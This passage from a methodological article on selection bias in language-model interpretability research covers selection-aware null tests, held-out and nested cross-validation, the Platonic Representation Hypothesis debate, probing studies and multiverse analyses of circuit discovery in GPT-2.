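A selection-aware null accounts only for the choices that the researcher repeats in it. Before computing dispersion, Brzezinka clipped the largest 1% of activations in each layer so that a few extreme neurons would not dominate. On the smallest model, four clipping settings gave best entropy scores of 0.910, 0.944, 0.890 and 0.905, and the study's main results use the setting that gave 0.944. The shuffled runs did not repeat this choice. If the four settings had acted as four independent searches, the floor for this model would rise from 0.701 to about 0.725, which is still well below 0.944, so the finding would hold.

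The evidence supports the claim that the smallest model's activations separate known from invented names, but it gives little support to claims about a particular layer. The model's best entropy score came from layer 22, which scored only 0.509 at one of the other clipping settings.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how a p-value can change as the null covers more of the search. The study concerns attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions in the text. Four of 192 heads had stood out in an experiment that switched heads off, and all four also ranked in the top 38 on a score for copying text. The probability of this by chance is 0.0013. When the null could pick the best of three cutoffs, the p-value rose to 0.0037, and when it could also pick the best of three scores, it rose to 0.0133. The result is still significant, but the p-value is ten times as large.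 (One of the reported figures looks too low. Searching over the three scores alone left the p-value at 0.0013, although three unrelated scores should roughly triple it.)

Shuffling the labels also can't distinguish a signal of interest from a confounder, because it breaks the labels' links with both. Invented names tend to be a little longer than famous ones. In the two smaller Bielik models, the number of tokens in an athlete's name alone separated known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.681. Brzezinka dealt with this by comparing known athletes with real but obscure ones, which removes any effect of the names being invented. The best dispersion scores were still 0.971 to 1.000.

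### Correct and incorrect answers about known athletes

The evidence that activations predict whether the model will answer correctly is much weaker. For each of the 42 known athletes, Brzezinka collected five answers per model and had another language model judge them against key facts. Brzezinka then compared the athletes each model got right with those it got wrong, using three thresholds for "right": all five answers correct, at least four, or at least three. Eight of the twelve combinations of model and threshold had at least eight athletes in each group.

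The highest score in those eight was 0.929, for a probe on the 11B model with 9 athletes wrong and 33 right. The best dispersion score for the same comparison was 0.681. Brzezinka's floors here each came from a single shuffle and ranged from 0.666 to 0.819. For the 7B model, the floor was 0.819 with groups of 18 and 24, and 0.728 with groups of 12 and 30. The less even split has the larger standard error and should have the higher floor, but it had the lower one, so the difference is noise.

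Scaling the floors from the main comparison gives a rough correction. With groups of 9 and 33, the standard error is 0.110, or 1.73 times as large as with two groups of 42. If the distance between the floor and 0.5 grows in proportion, the probe's floor rises from 0.730 to about 0.90, and the probe's result of 0.929 is only just above that. By the same scaling, one other probe result exceeds its floor (0.897 for the 7B model, against about 0.85), six do not, and none of the eight dispersion results does. The 0.929 is also the best of eight related comparisons, so a null that repeated this choice would set a higher floor. Brzezinka reasonably calls the result suggestive but not established.

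### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A more consequential use of the method concerns the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks' activations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when one network is trained on images and another on text. The proposed reason is that the networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (ICML 2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue that much of the evidence came from two statistical effects, one due to the networks' width and the other to selection.

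They repeated the original test with 1,024 images and their captions. A vision model processes the images, a language model processes the captions, and a similarity score measures whether the two models arrange the 1,024 items in the same way. One common score is linear *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per item and each column's mean subtracted. Then

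$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. CKA is a *global* measure, because it depends on the relations between all pairs of items. A *local* measure, mutual nearest neighbours, finds each item's ten nearest neighbours in both models and reports the average fraction that they share.

Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two models should match, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while a 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected highest score for unrelated models is at most a constant plus a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of layer pairs. The earlier bound for normal errors grows at the same rate, and it rises from 3.15 to 3.71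 standard deviations as the number of pairs goes from 144 to 960. Deeper models can therefore appear more alike because they have more layer pairs.

They also simulated this, because an upper bound alone doesn't prove that it happens. They filled the layers of two artificial models with independent random numbers and increased the number of layers from 2 to 128. The highest CKA rose steadily, although the models had nothing in common. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum reduced the problem but did not remove it. The simulated layers were independent of one another, which makes the effect of selection larger than it would be in real networks with similar neighbouring layers.

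Width inflates CKA even for one pair of layers chosen in advance. CKA compares the inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$ in one model with those in the other, and the comparison includes each item's product with itself. Those self-products are always positive, so they make unrelated activations look similar. If both layers spread their variance evenly over $d$ directions, the expected CKA of unrelated activations for $n$ items is roughly

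$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 items, this is 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so their participation ratio replaces $d$, which makes the inflation smaller. Mutual nearest neighbours avoids this inflation because two unrelated models share, on average, $k/(n-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours at any width. For ten neighbours, that is about 0.01.

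### Calibrating the highest similarity

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects together with a selection-aware null, which they build by shuffling which caption belongs to which image. They apply the same shuffle to all layers of the language model, because a different shuffle for each layer would destroy the correlations between layers and make the null's maximums too high. Westfall and Young described this kind of test for a maximum in 1993, and Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the few best pairs.

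If $T$ is the highest observed similarity and $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the null, the calibrated score is

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the floor scores 0. For example, an observed similarity of 0.6 with a floor of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

They then compared 12 language models with a range of vision models, 204 pairs in all, and calculated the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability.

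| Similarity measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (global) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (global) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=10$ (local) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual neighbours, $k=100$ (local) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The convergence in global measures largely disappears, while the local measure is unaffected. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are neighbours. They found no comparable agreement on how close those neighbours are. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances gave raw scores near 1.0, but for most pairs of models these scores were no higher than expected by chance.

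Global similarity remained after calibration. All 204 pairs of models were significantly more alike than chance on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of 0.002, the smallest that 500 shuffles can give. Calibration removed the increase in similarity with capability, though only part of it for linear CKA. The remaining correlation of 0.45 could reflect a weaker real trend or no trend, because the 204 pairs involve just 12 language models.

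Unbiased CKA helps to separate the effect of width from that of selection, because it leaves out the self-products, so width no longer raises the expected score of unrelated layers. Its raw correlation with capability is 0.65, compared with 0.86 for linear CKA, which suggests that width produced some of the original trend. The further fall to −0.01 would then have to come from selection.

But selection looks too weak to cause it. For one pair of unrelated layers, the standard deviation of unbiased CKA is about $\sqrt2/n$, or 0.0014 with 1,024 items. The highest of a thousand such scores should be around 0.01. Subtracting the same floor from every pair of models wouldn't change the correlation, and the floors should differ by less than 0.01. So either the raw scores rose only very slightly with capability, or the calibration removed something other than chance similarity.

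Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October, that the loss of the global trend can come from calibrating a maximum over layers, and that global convergence is therefore still an open question. Calibrating a maximum can hide a real similarity. In a made-up example with linear CKA, two models have one pair of wide layers with a chance similarity of 0.50, and another pair with a chance similarity of 0.05 and an observed similarity of 0.55. If 0.55 is the highest observed score, it is the one reported. The wide layers set the chance level for the maximum at about 0.50, so the calibrated score is 0.10. Calibrating the second pair on its own would give 0.53. If larger models have more layers with a high chance similarity, the chance level for their maximum rises too, and this can cancel a real increase elsewhere in the network.

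The test is still valid. A similarity above the floor is still evidence of a real relationship, and the false-positive rate is still at most 5%. Problems arise when the distance above the floor is used to measure the strength of the relationship and then compared between models with different floors. The local result doesn't depend on this, because the chance level for neighbour overlap is so low that calibration hardly changes the scores. Shi and colleagues object to the inference drawn from the local result because neighbour overlap is a weak criterion that models can meet without sharing a common representation. Gröger and colleagues agree that local agreement doesn't imply global agreement.

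### What passing the test leaves unknown

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* is a simpler example. It looks for a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, that separates true sentences from false ones. The sentences come in pairs that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The study scans 29 layers and reports the highest AUROC on held-out pairs. For the null, it randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within each pair and repeats the scan, doing this 200 times.

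On 45 pairs of common facts, the best AUROC was 0.938. The null distribution had a mean of 0.588 and a 95th percentile of 0.664, and none of the 200 shuffled runs reached the observed score, so the p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005. The best AUROC was 0.792 on 250 pairs of more obscure facts and 0.638 on a mixed set of 250 pairs. Both scores also exceeded all 200 shuffled runs, so all three results have the same p-value, the lowest possible with 200 runs, even though the effects differ greatly in size. The score of 0.638 is below the 95th percentile for the 45 common facts, but it exceeded the one for its own data set because a larger sample has a narrower null distribution. A threshold from one data set therefore can't be reused for another.

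The null measures how far selection raises the best score when there is no signal, so subtracting that amount from an observed score gives the wrong answer when there is a signal. For the smallest Bielik model, the best dispersion score on shuffled labels averaged about 0.15 above the true value of 0.5. Subtracting 0.15 from the observed 0.946 would give 0.80, which is almost certainly too low, because an AUROC close to 1 varies less between samples than one close to 0.5. Brzezinka's confidence interval for the 0.946 runs from 0.887 to 0.988, which implies a standard error of about 0.026, compared with 0.063 for an AUROC of 0.5. Even if all 64 combinations of layer and measure were equally good and had independent errors, selection would then add only about 0.06. Real differences between layers and shared errors would reduce this further, but researchers can estimate by how much only with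 data that played no part in the choice, not with shuffled labels.

Publishing only results that pass the floor makes the overstatement worse for weak effects. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.65 and the floor is 0.701. Each study that passes has found a real signal but overstates it by at least 0.05.

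## Choosing on one part of the data and scoring on another

A researcher can find out how much selection has raised a score by testing the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. *Held-out selection* builds this second test into the analysis. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled sentences and twelve layers to choose from. The researcher trains a probe at each layer on 600 of the sentences, compares the twelve probes on another 200, then scores only the winning probe on the last 200 and reports that score.

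Luck on the comparison sentences may have helped the winning probe to win, but it has no bearing on the last 200. Let $\mu_i$ be the true accuracy of probe $i$, $w_i$ the probability that the comparison picks it, and $Y_i$ its score on the last 200 sentences. Then

$$E[\text{reported score}]=\sum_i w_i\,E[Y_i\mid i\text{ wins}]=\sum_i w_i\,E[Y_i]=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i.$$

The middle step requires the data used for choosing to be independent of the data used for scoring. If we use the same sentences for both, $E[Y_i\mid i\text{ wins}]$ is usually higher than $\mu_i$, because a probe wins more often when its errors happen to be favourable.

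Held-out scoring gives an unbiased estimate of the sum on the right, which is the true accuracy of the chosen probe, averaged over the choices the researcher might have made with that amount of data. This average is generally lower than the true accuracy of the best probe. But if the options are unbiased estimators of one quantity, every $\mu_i$ equals the true value, so the held-out result is also an unbiased estimate of that value.

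Splitting the data can't correct a rung's own bias. In the earlier two-rung example, the true value was 0, the rungs had expected values of 0 and −0.5, and the smaller estimate averaged −0.85. If the researcher chooses on half the data and scores on the other half, each half has a standard error of 1.41 instead of 1. The researcher then chooses the biased rung 60% of the time, and the reported number averages −0.5 × 0.60 = −0.30. Scoring on separate data removes the error from selecting on noise, and the remaining error comes from the biased rung.

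### Nested cross-validation

Setting aside 200 sentences for a single score is wasteful when data are scarce. *Nested cross-validation* uses every sentence for scoring once:

1. Divide the data into five parts and set one aside.
2. Cross-validate every layer on the other four parts, testing on one at a time.
3. Choose the layer with the best average.
4. Train a new probe at that layer on all four parts, and score it on the part set aside.
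5. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five scores.

With twelve layers this takes 245 probe fits, compared with 60 for ordinary cross-validation. The five rounds may choose different layers, so the average scores the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any single layer.

Ordinary cross-validation lacks this protection, because the researcher picks the layer from the same test results that supply its score.

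### Errors in opposite directions

No method can estimate the best of several true values without bias in every case. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) gives an argument for this that is easiest to follow for two options with normal errors. The average result of any estimator changes smoothly as the two true values change, but the larger true value, as a function of both, has a corner where they are equal. The two functions therefore can't match for all pairs of true values, so every estimator is biased for some pairs.

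The two common methods are biased in opposite directions. On average, the raw maximum is at or above the best true value, while the cross-validated result is at or below it because a weighted average of true values can't exceed the highest of them. The best true value therefore lies between the two averages, and the gap between them is the sum of the sizes of the two biases.

Cross-validation is unbiased when all the true values are equal, which is the case where the raw maximum is most biased. Van Hasselt simulated 1,000 advertisements that each had a true click rate of 50%, with 100 visitors per advertisement. The highest observed rate was more than 15 percentage points too high on average, while the cross-validation estimate was unbiased.

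But cross-validation can also be more biased than simply taking the best estimate. With 30 advertisements whose true rates ranged from 2% to 5%, and 10,000 visitors each, even leave-one-out cross-validation, which sets aside one observation at a time, was more biased than the raw maximum. In another test, van Hasselt fitted curves of varying complexity to 81 noisy points, where the lowest achievable error was 4.34. On average, the lowest cross-validated error was 0.018 too low, while the nested leave-one-out estimate was 0.190 too high. A researcher claiming that a method works well may still prefer the nested estimate, because it tends to make the method look worse than it is.

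One of van Hasselt's examples doesn't fit his theory. In Varma and Simon's simulation with no difference between the classes, every setting of the classifier had a true error of 50%. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 41.7%, and nested cross-validation gave 54.2%. Van Hasselt attributes the 4.2 points above the true error to a downward bias in estimated performance, but under his theorem that bias is zero when all settings perform equally well.

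A more likely cause is a slight dependence between training and test data. If the two classes are the same size, removing one sample for testing makes its class the minority in the training data. A classifier that favours the majority class will then tend to misclassify that sample.

### A large drop: 1,024 attention heads

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked whether the distances between demographic groups inside the language model Mistral-7B reflect the differences in their opinions. Each of the 169 groups combined two attributes, such as being aged 30–49 and being a Democrat. Robbani described each group to the model in a short prompt, recorded the activations at the last token, and calculated the distance between the activations for each pair of groups. Robbani then compared these distances with those between the same groups' answers in the American Trends Panel, a US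 opinion survey run by Pew. The score for a location in the network is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

There were 1,089 locations to search, of which 1,024 were attention heads. Robbani corrected the highest head's score in two ways.

- **Holding out a prompt.** The prompts came in four wordings, including a first-person statement and a question with its answer. Robbani chose the head using three of them, scored it on the fourth, and rotated through all four.
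- **Holding out groups.** Robbani split the groups at random into two halves, chose the head on one half and scored it on the other. The result is the median of 200 such splits.

| Attribute pair | Highest head | Held-out prompt | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
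| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The drop ranges from 0.05 to 0.24. For race and religion, the weakest pair, the correlation loses between 29% and 53% of its size.

These drops only approximate the selection bias. The groups and the survey answers are the same in both steps, so the held-out prompt removes only luck that is specific to a wording. A head that matches the survey by chance for these groups keeps that advantage. On the other hand, the highest scores come from activations averaged over all four wordings, while the held-out score uses one. A single wording is noisier, so the correlation would probably fall even without selection.

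Holding out groups is closer to a proper separation, but it leaves little data. Age and party together define 18 groups, which give 153 distances. Splitting the groups into two halves of nine leaves 36 distances in each half, and the 81 distances between the halves aren't used. A choice based on 36 distances will often miss the best head, which lowers the held-out score for the reason given in van Hasselt's theorem. The halves also aren't fully independent, since they share many of the same ages and parties.

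Robbani also reshuffled the group labels and repeated the search. The highest correlation among the 1,024 heads then averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the attribute pair, with a 95th percentile of 0.34 to 0.46. All six of the highest real scores exceeded the 95th percentiles. The held-out scores shouldn't be compared with those percentiles, because held-out scores are no longer inflated by picking the best of 1,024 heads.

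Held-out scoring also makes comparisons fairer when one method has more options than another. Robbani compared the heads with the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer adds to, which offers only 33 locations. For age and party, the best head beat the best residual location by 0.74 to 0.51. When both went through the same held-out procedure, the scores were 0.52 and 0.39, so the advantage shrank from 0.23 to 0.13. For education and income it shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. (These held-out scores are lower than the table's because the procedure chose each location by its average over three wordings, which Robbani describes as slightly more conservative.)

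### A small drop: twelve layers

*Selection optimism* is a selection procedure's score on the data used to select, minus its score on other data. Acharya and colleagues measured it for their probes of spelling. They divided about 800 examples per task into three folds, keeping all examples of a word together. For each test fold, they chose the layer with the best average accuracy on the other two folds and scored it on the test fold. Averaged over 16 models, the highest accuracy of any layer exceeded this held-out accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

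The researchers had decided in advance to restate their earlier results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and rose clearly with model depth, but neither happened. They also probed twelve layers in every model, regardless of depth, so deeper models didn't get more chances to score well.

The paper acknowledges that its selection is not fully nested. It chooses the layer for fold 1 using accuracies measured on folds 2 and 3, but the probe tested on fold 2 was trained partly on fold 1, so the labels in fold 1 can still influence the choice. This effect is probably small, but it means 0.019 isn't a strict upper limit on the selection bias.

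Three differences probably explain why the drop was so much smaller than in Mistral-7B. Neither study tests them separately, so the explanations below are inferred from the designs.

- **The number of options** accounts for about a factor of two. With independent errors, the best of twelve equal options averages 1.63 standard errors too high, and the best of 1,024 averages 3.25.
- **The noise** differs more. An accuracy between 50% and 90% on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.011 to 0.018. For the best head to average 0.21 to 0.32 on shuffled labels, each head's correlation must have a standard error of at least roughly 0.06 to 0.10.
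- **Shared errors** probably reduced the optimism further. Twelve equally good layers with independent errors would produce an optimism of about 0.02 to 0.03. The measured values are lower, which would fit layers that misjudge the same words, or layers that really differ in quality.

Real differences between options also matter for the heads. If all the heads were equally good, the drops should be close to the 0.21 to 0.32 seen with shuffled labels, but most were far smaller.

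### Three rules for choosing a layer

The rule for choosing can matter more than the amount of noise, as the table shows for the medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, described earlier. It gives the average fall in AUROC from textbook style to the three other styles. The two approximate values were calculated from the means.

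| Rule for choosing the layer | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each style separately | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| One layer, best on average over all styles | 0.049 | 0.061 | about 0.12 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| One layer, best on textbook style | 0.177 | 0.162 | about 0.15 | 0.148 | 0.160 |

Gemma-2-2B has the smallest fall under the first rule and the largest under the third. A reader looking for the model whose probe works best on unfamiliar writing would therefore choose Gemma-2-2B based on the first row but avoid it based on the third.

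The rule also affects the study's main conclusion, that a change of style harms the probe less than a change of data set. At the layer that was best on textbook style, the probe's score fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA and by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, two other sets of exam questions. The matching figure for a change of style is 0.160, not the 0.095 that the researchers emphasise. The fall on MedMCQA is therefore about 1.3 times as large as the fall from a change of style, not twice as large, and the fall on MMLU-medical is smaller than the fall from a change of style.

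None of the three rules is fully held-out selection. The probes never trained on the 100 test facts, but the researchers used those facts both to choose the layers and to score them. Under the third rule, this raises the textbook score more than the other scores, so 0.160 is probably somewhat too large. Choosing the layer on a separate set of textbook facts would remove that error.

The study describes its choice of layer as stable because eight layers typically had confidence intervals overlapping that of the best one. This shows that many layers have similar scores, which is reassuring if it doesn't matter which layer is used, but similar scores also make selection bias larger.

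### A setting chosen after the sweep

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, the model reads nine numbered sentences while the researchers alter its activations at one of them, and then has to name that sentence. The researchers tried 25 settings, combining five layers with five strengths of alteration. They ran each setting with three random seeds. Each seed supplied 40 passages, and the researchers altered the activations at each sentence in turn, so each setting had 360 trials per seed. To score the model's answers, they chose the setting using two seeds, tested it on the third, and repeated this so that each seed was the test seed once.

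For the finished model, all three rounds picked layer 0 at strength 4, the setting that gave the 89.6% accuracy mentioned earlier. When every round agrees, the held-out average equals the highest raw average, so the measured optimism is zero. Layer 6 at the same strength gave the much lower figure of 37.7%. That figure varied only between 35.8% and 41.1% across seeds, so the difference between the two layers is real.

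The main analysis applies that one setting throughout the model's training. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe locates the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers are at chance (11.1%). The researchers chose this setting after examining the full sweep, which included all three seeds, so no seed was left to test the choice. The agreement between rounds suggests that this hardly affected the finished model's score, but it doesn't show that the setting was equally fair to earlier versions, which might have answered better at another setting.

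The supporting curves use separate settings for the probe and the model's answers, each chosen on two seeds and scored on the third. Each seed is used twice for choosing and once for scoring, so the three scores aren't independent. The researchers therefore warn against reading the error bars as if they came from three separate experiments.

### What splitting costs

Splitting the data increases random error because each step uses less of it. In the earlier example of five unbiased estimators with independent normal errors, each estimate from the full data has a mean squared error of 1, and the smallest of the five has an error of 1.80. Choosing on one half of the data and scoring on the other removes the bias but gives 2.00, because the score uses only half the data. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results lowers this to 1.34, which is still worse than using any one of the five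 on all the data without comparing them.

The best way to divide the data depends on the problem. Van Hasselt tested a reversed cross-validation that chooses on one small part of the data and scores on the rest. With 3,000 advertisements it was almost the most accurate method, because many advertisements were nearly as good as the best and a precise score mattered more than the right choice. With 30 advertisements it was by far the least accurate. The common default of choosing on nine tenths and scoring on one tenth was never the most accurate method in his experiments.

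The chosen head can also change from one split to another. In Robbani's 200 random splits for religion and party, one head was chosen 87 times. For race and religion, no head was chosen more than 22 times. The held-out correlation of 0.21 is therefore an average over many heads, so it supports a claim about what such a search finds but gives little support to a claim about any particular head.

Held-out scores are also too high if the parts share material, which researchers call *leakage*. The medical study first tested its other three styles on all 500 facts, including 400 that the probe was trained on in textbook style. AUROC fell by an average of 0.053 on all 500 facts but by 0.095 on the facts that weren't used in training, so including the training facts had hidden almost half of the effect. Acharya and colleagues put different words in each part, but those words could share the fragments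 into which a language model divides them, so a probe can recognise the ending of a new word from training. This kind of leakage raises the accuracy of every layer, so comparing selected with held-out accuracy won't reveal it.

An early test by Acharya and colleagues shows how hard it can be to avoid leakage when there is little data. They trained a probe to identify the most frequent letter in each of about 100 words. When they split the examples at random, the same words appeared in the training and test data, and the probe scored 100%. When they made sure no word appeared in both, only about 26 words were left to train on, and accuracy fell to 35.8%, barely above the 30.9% from always giving the most common answer. With 6,000 words, split the same way, accuracy was 84.5%, against 25.6% for the most common answer. The tests differed in other ways too, but the small pool of words gave one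 result that was far too high and another that was far too low.

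## Running an analysis under every defensible setting

With held-out selection, researchers still report only one result, so readers can't tell how far apart the others were. In a *multiverse analysis*, researchers run the analysis under every combination of defensible settings and report all the results. In the earlier example with 216 combinations, they would publish all 216 scores.

The idea comes from psychology. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used simulations and two real experiments to show that undisclosed flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly raises the false-positive rate. They tested an impossible hypothesis, that listening to a song makes people younger, and got a significant result.

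Steegen and colleagues introduced multiverse analysis in a 2016 paper, and *Explanation Multiplicity* models its design on theirs. Their example was a published finding that fertility affects women's self-reported religiosity, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original analysis gave a p-value of 0.012. There were several reasonable ways to define the fertile days, classify the relationships and exclude participants, making 120 combinations. Only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05, and one would expect 6 if there were no effect.

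*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a related method. Researchers list all the *specifications*, or combinations of settings, that are justified, valid and not redundant, then plot the results and test them jointly. *Specification curve analysis* (2020), by the same psychologists, applied the method to three published findings. One was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

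The spread of results in a multiverse is the range from which a selective analyst could have picked. Selection can't have mattered much if the range is narrow, but it could have if the range is wide, although the analyst may have chosen innocently. The range is not a confidence interval, because someone chose the settings rather than sampling them at random, and one unusual setting can widen it. The true value can also lie outside the range, as with the four dimension estimators that agreed closely but were all too low.

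### How researchers find a circuit

The largest multiverse analysis of a language model's internals concerns *circuit discovery*, the search for a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour. A language model consists of attention heads and MLP blocks (small neural networks that process each position in the text separately). Each component reads what earlier components add to the residual stream, so researchers can draw an *edge* from each component to every later one that reads its output. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 edges, counting each head's three kinds of input separately. A *circuit* is a subset of these edges.

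To test an edge, researchers can use a method called patching. Suppose the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this prompt and on a corrupted version with other names. They then rerun the original prompt, but replace the signal along one edge with the signal from the corrupted run. If the probability of "Mary" drops sharply, the edge matters for this behaviour.

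Testing every edge in this way on many prompts is slow. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each signal. Researchers then rank the edges by estimated effect and keep the highest-ranked ones.

Researchers make a choice at every step. They can substitute zero or an average (different kinds of *ablation*) instead of the corrupted signal. They must also decide how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure the change in the output and how many edges to keep.

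### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale varied seven such choices at once, using GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The motive was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of their systems. If a provider includes a circuit in that documentation, a second competent analyst with the same model and software should be able to produce a compatible one.

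Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan in advance. Two of the seven kinds of ablation don't use corrupted prompts, and the other five can each be combined with four kinds of corruption, which makes 22 combinations. Multiplying these by six discovery objectives (the quantities by which the search ranks edges), two prompt variants, five seeds, four metrics and three thresholds for circuit size gives 15,840 settings. A seventh objective would have raised the total to 18,480, but it crashed in the software.

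A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed in size. Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim, because the rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in the other 52.3%.

If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications lead to claim $c$, the probability that two specifications chosen at random disagree is

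$$F=1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

This was 73.2%, and with nine possible claims it could not have been much higher than 88.9%. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results, and the next most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, for 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a claim is fit to file only if at least 80% of the specifications support it, even under the loosest standard considered.

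The table gives the disagreement that remains when both specifications in a pair must share one setting.

| Shared setting | Options | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Kind of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Kind of corruption | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

Agreeing on a metric helps most, but it still leaves three pairs in five with different claims.

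The exact percentages depend on the program that writes the claims. Other ways of dividing circuits into size classes gave 70 to 77% disagreement, and leaving size out of the claim gave 57%. A simpler statement, intended for people affected by a system's decision, has only two possible values but still differed in 39.5% of pairs. The study is a preprint by one author and covers one task in one small model. Mahale planned a replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026.

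### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. Much of this low overlap follows from the circuits' sizes, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the searches found different things. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, with a third having exactly 10 and 36% having 5,000 or more. The measure of overlap, the *Jaccard index*, divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either circuit. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 5,000-edge circuit therefore has an overlap of only 0.2%. Given the published counts of circuits at each size, 47% of all pairs could not have exceeded 4%, even if the smaller circuit had always been part of the larger one.

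Circuit size also explains much of the conflict between the claims about early and late layers. Every circuit with at least 5,000 edges led to the claim about early layers, and these circuits supplied 87% of the specifications behind that claim. Although Mahale regards the two most common claims as contradictory, they could describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail, because a few edges in late layers can belong to a large circuit that the program assigns to early layers.

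Even when circuits were the same size, Mahale found that 27.5% of pairs led to different claims. This figure includes the largest circuits, where no pair did. Among circuits with fewer than 5,000 edges, the published figures imply that about 45% of same-size pairs led to different claims.

The pooled figures can be misleading, as a comparison of these circuits with random sets of edges of equal size shows. Across all sizes, the random sets disagreed less often than the discovered circuits, in 67.7% of pairs against 73.2%. Within sizes, the random sets disagreed more often, in 42.3% of pairs against 27.5%, so Mahale concludes that the discovered circuits do carry information.

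That advantage holds only for circuits of up to 200 edges. With 10 edges, 45% of discovered pairs disagreed, compared with 73% of random pairs. Between 500 and 2,000 edges, the random sets were more consistent, but only because a random set that large touches nearly every component and so almost always leads to the same claim.

### Random error and systematic differences

The effect of selecting an estimate depends on whether the specifications disagree by chance or because they differ systematically. In Mahale's study, the seed determines which prompts the analysis uses. When both specifications in a pair used the same seed, disagreement fell by only 0.1 percentage points, so different samples of prompts can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

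This comparison doesn't exclude every kind of random error, because two methods can respond differently to the peculiarities of the same prompts. A breakdown of the variation in circuit size gives stronger evidence. The kind of ablation, its combination with the kind of corruption, the threshold and the metric account for 88% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size, which leaves at most 12% for chance in the choice of prompts and everything else. Since so much of the disagreement about claims comes from differences in size, most of that disagreement must be systematic too.

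More prompts would therefore make each specification's result more repeatable, but the differences between specifications would remain, as the fixed offsets between rungs do. An analyst who prefers the early-layer claim could keep choosing settings that produce it, however much data there was, and scoring that choice on held-out prompts wouldn't expose the problem.

Averaging over the grid doesn't solve the problem either, because the average depends on which options are in the grid and which specifications are discarded. Here, the rule for choosing a circuit's size discarded only 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, a metric of how much the output suffers when the circuit is removed, but 63 to 78% of those that used the other three metrics. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%, and the most common claim might have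 been different with equal shares. An analyst also can't sensibly average early and late layers to get middle layers, a conclusion that only 8.5% of the specifications supported.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a larger role for random error. They treated a circuit as an estimate and measured how much it changed with the data and with the method separately. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model, on up to three tasks each. The tasks were the completion with names, matching a verb to its subject, and predicting a later year than the one in the prompt.

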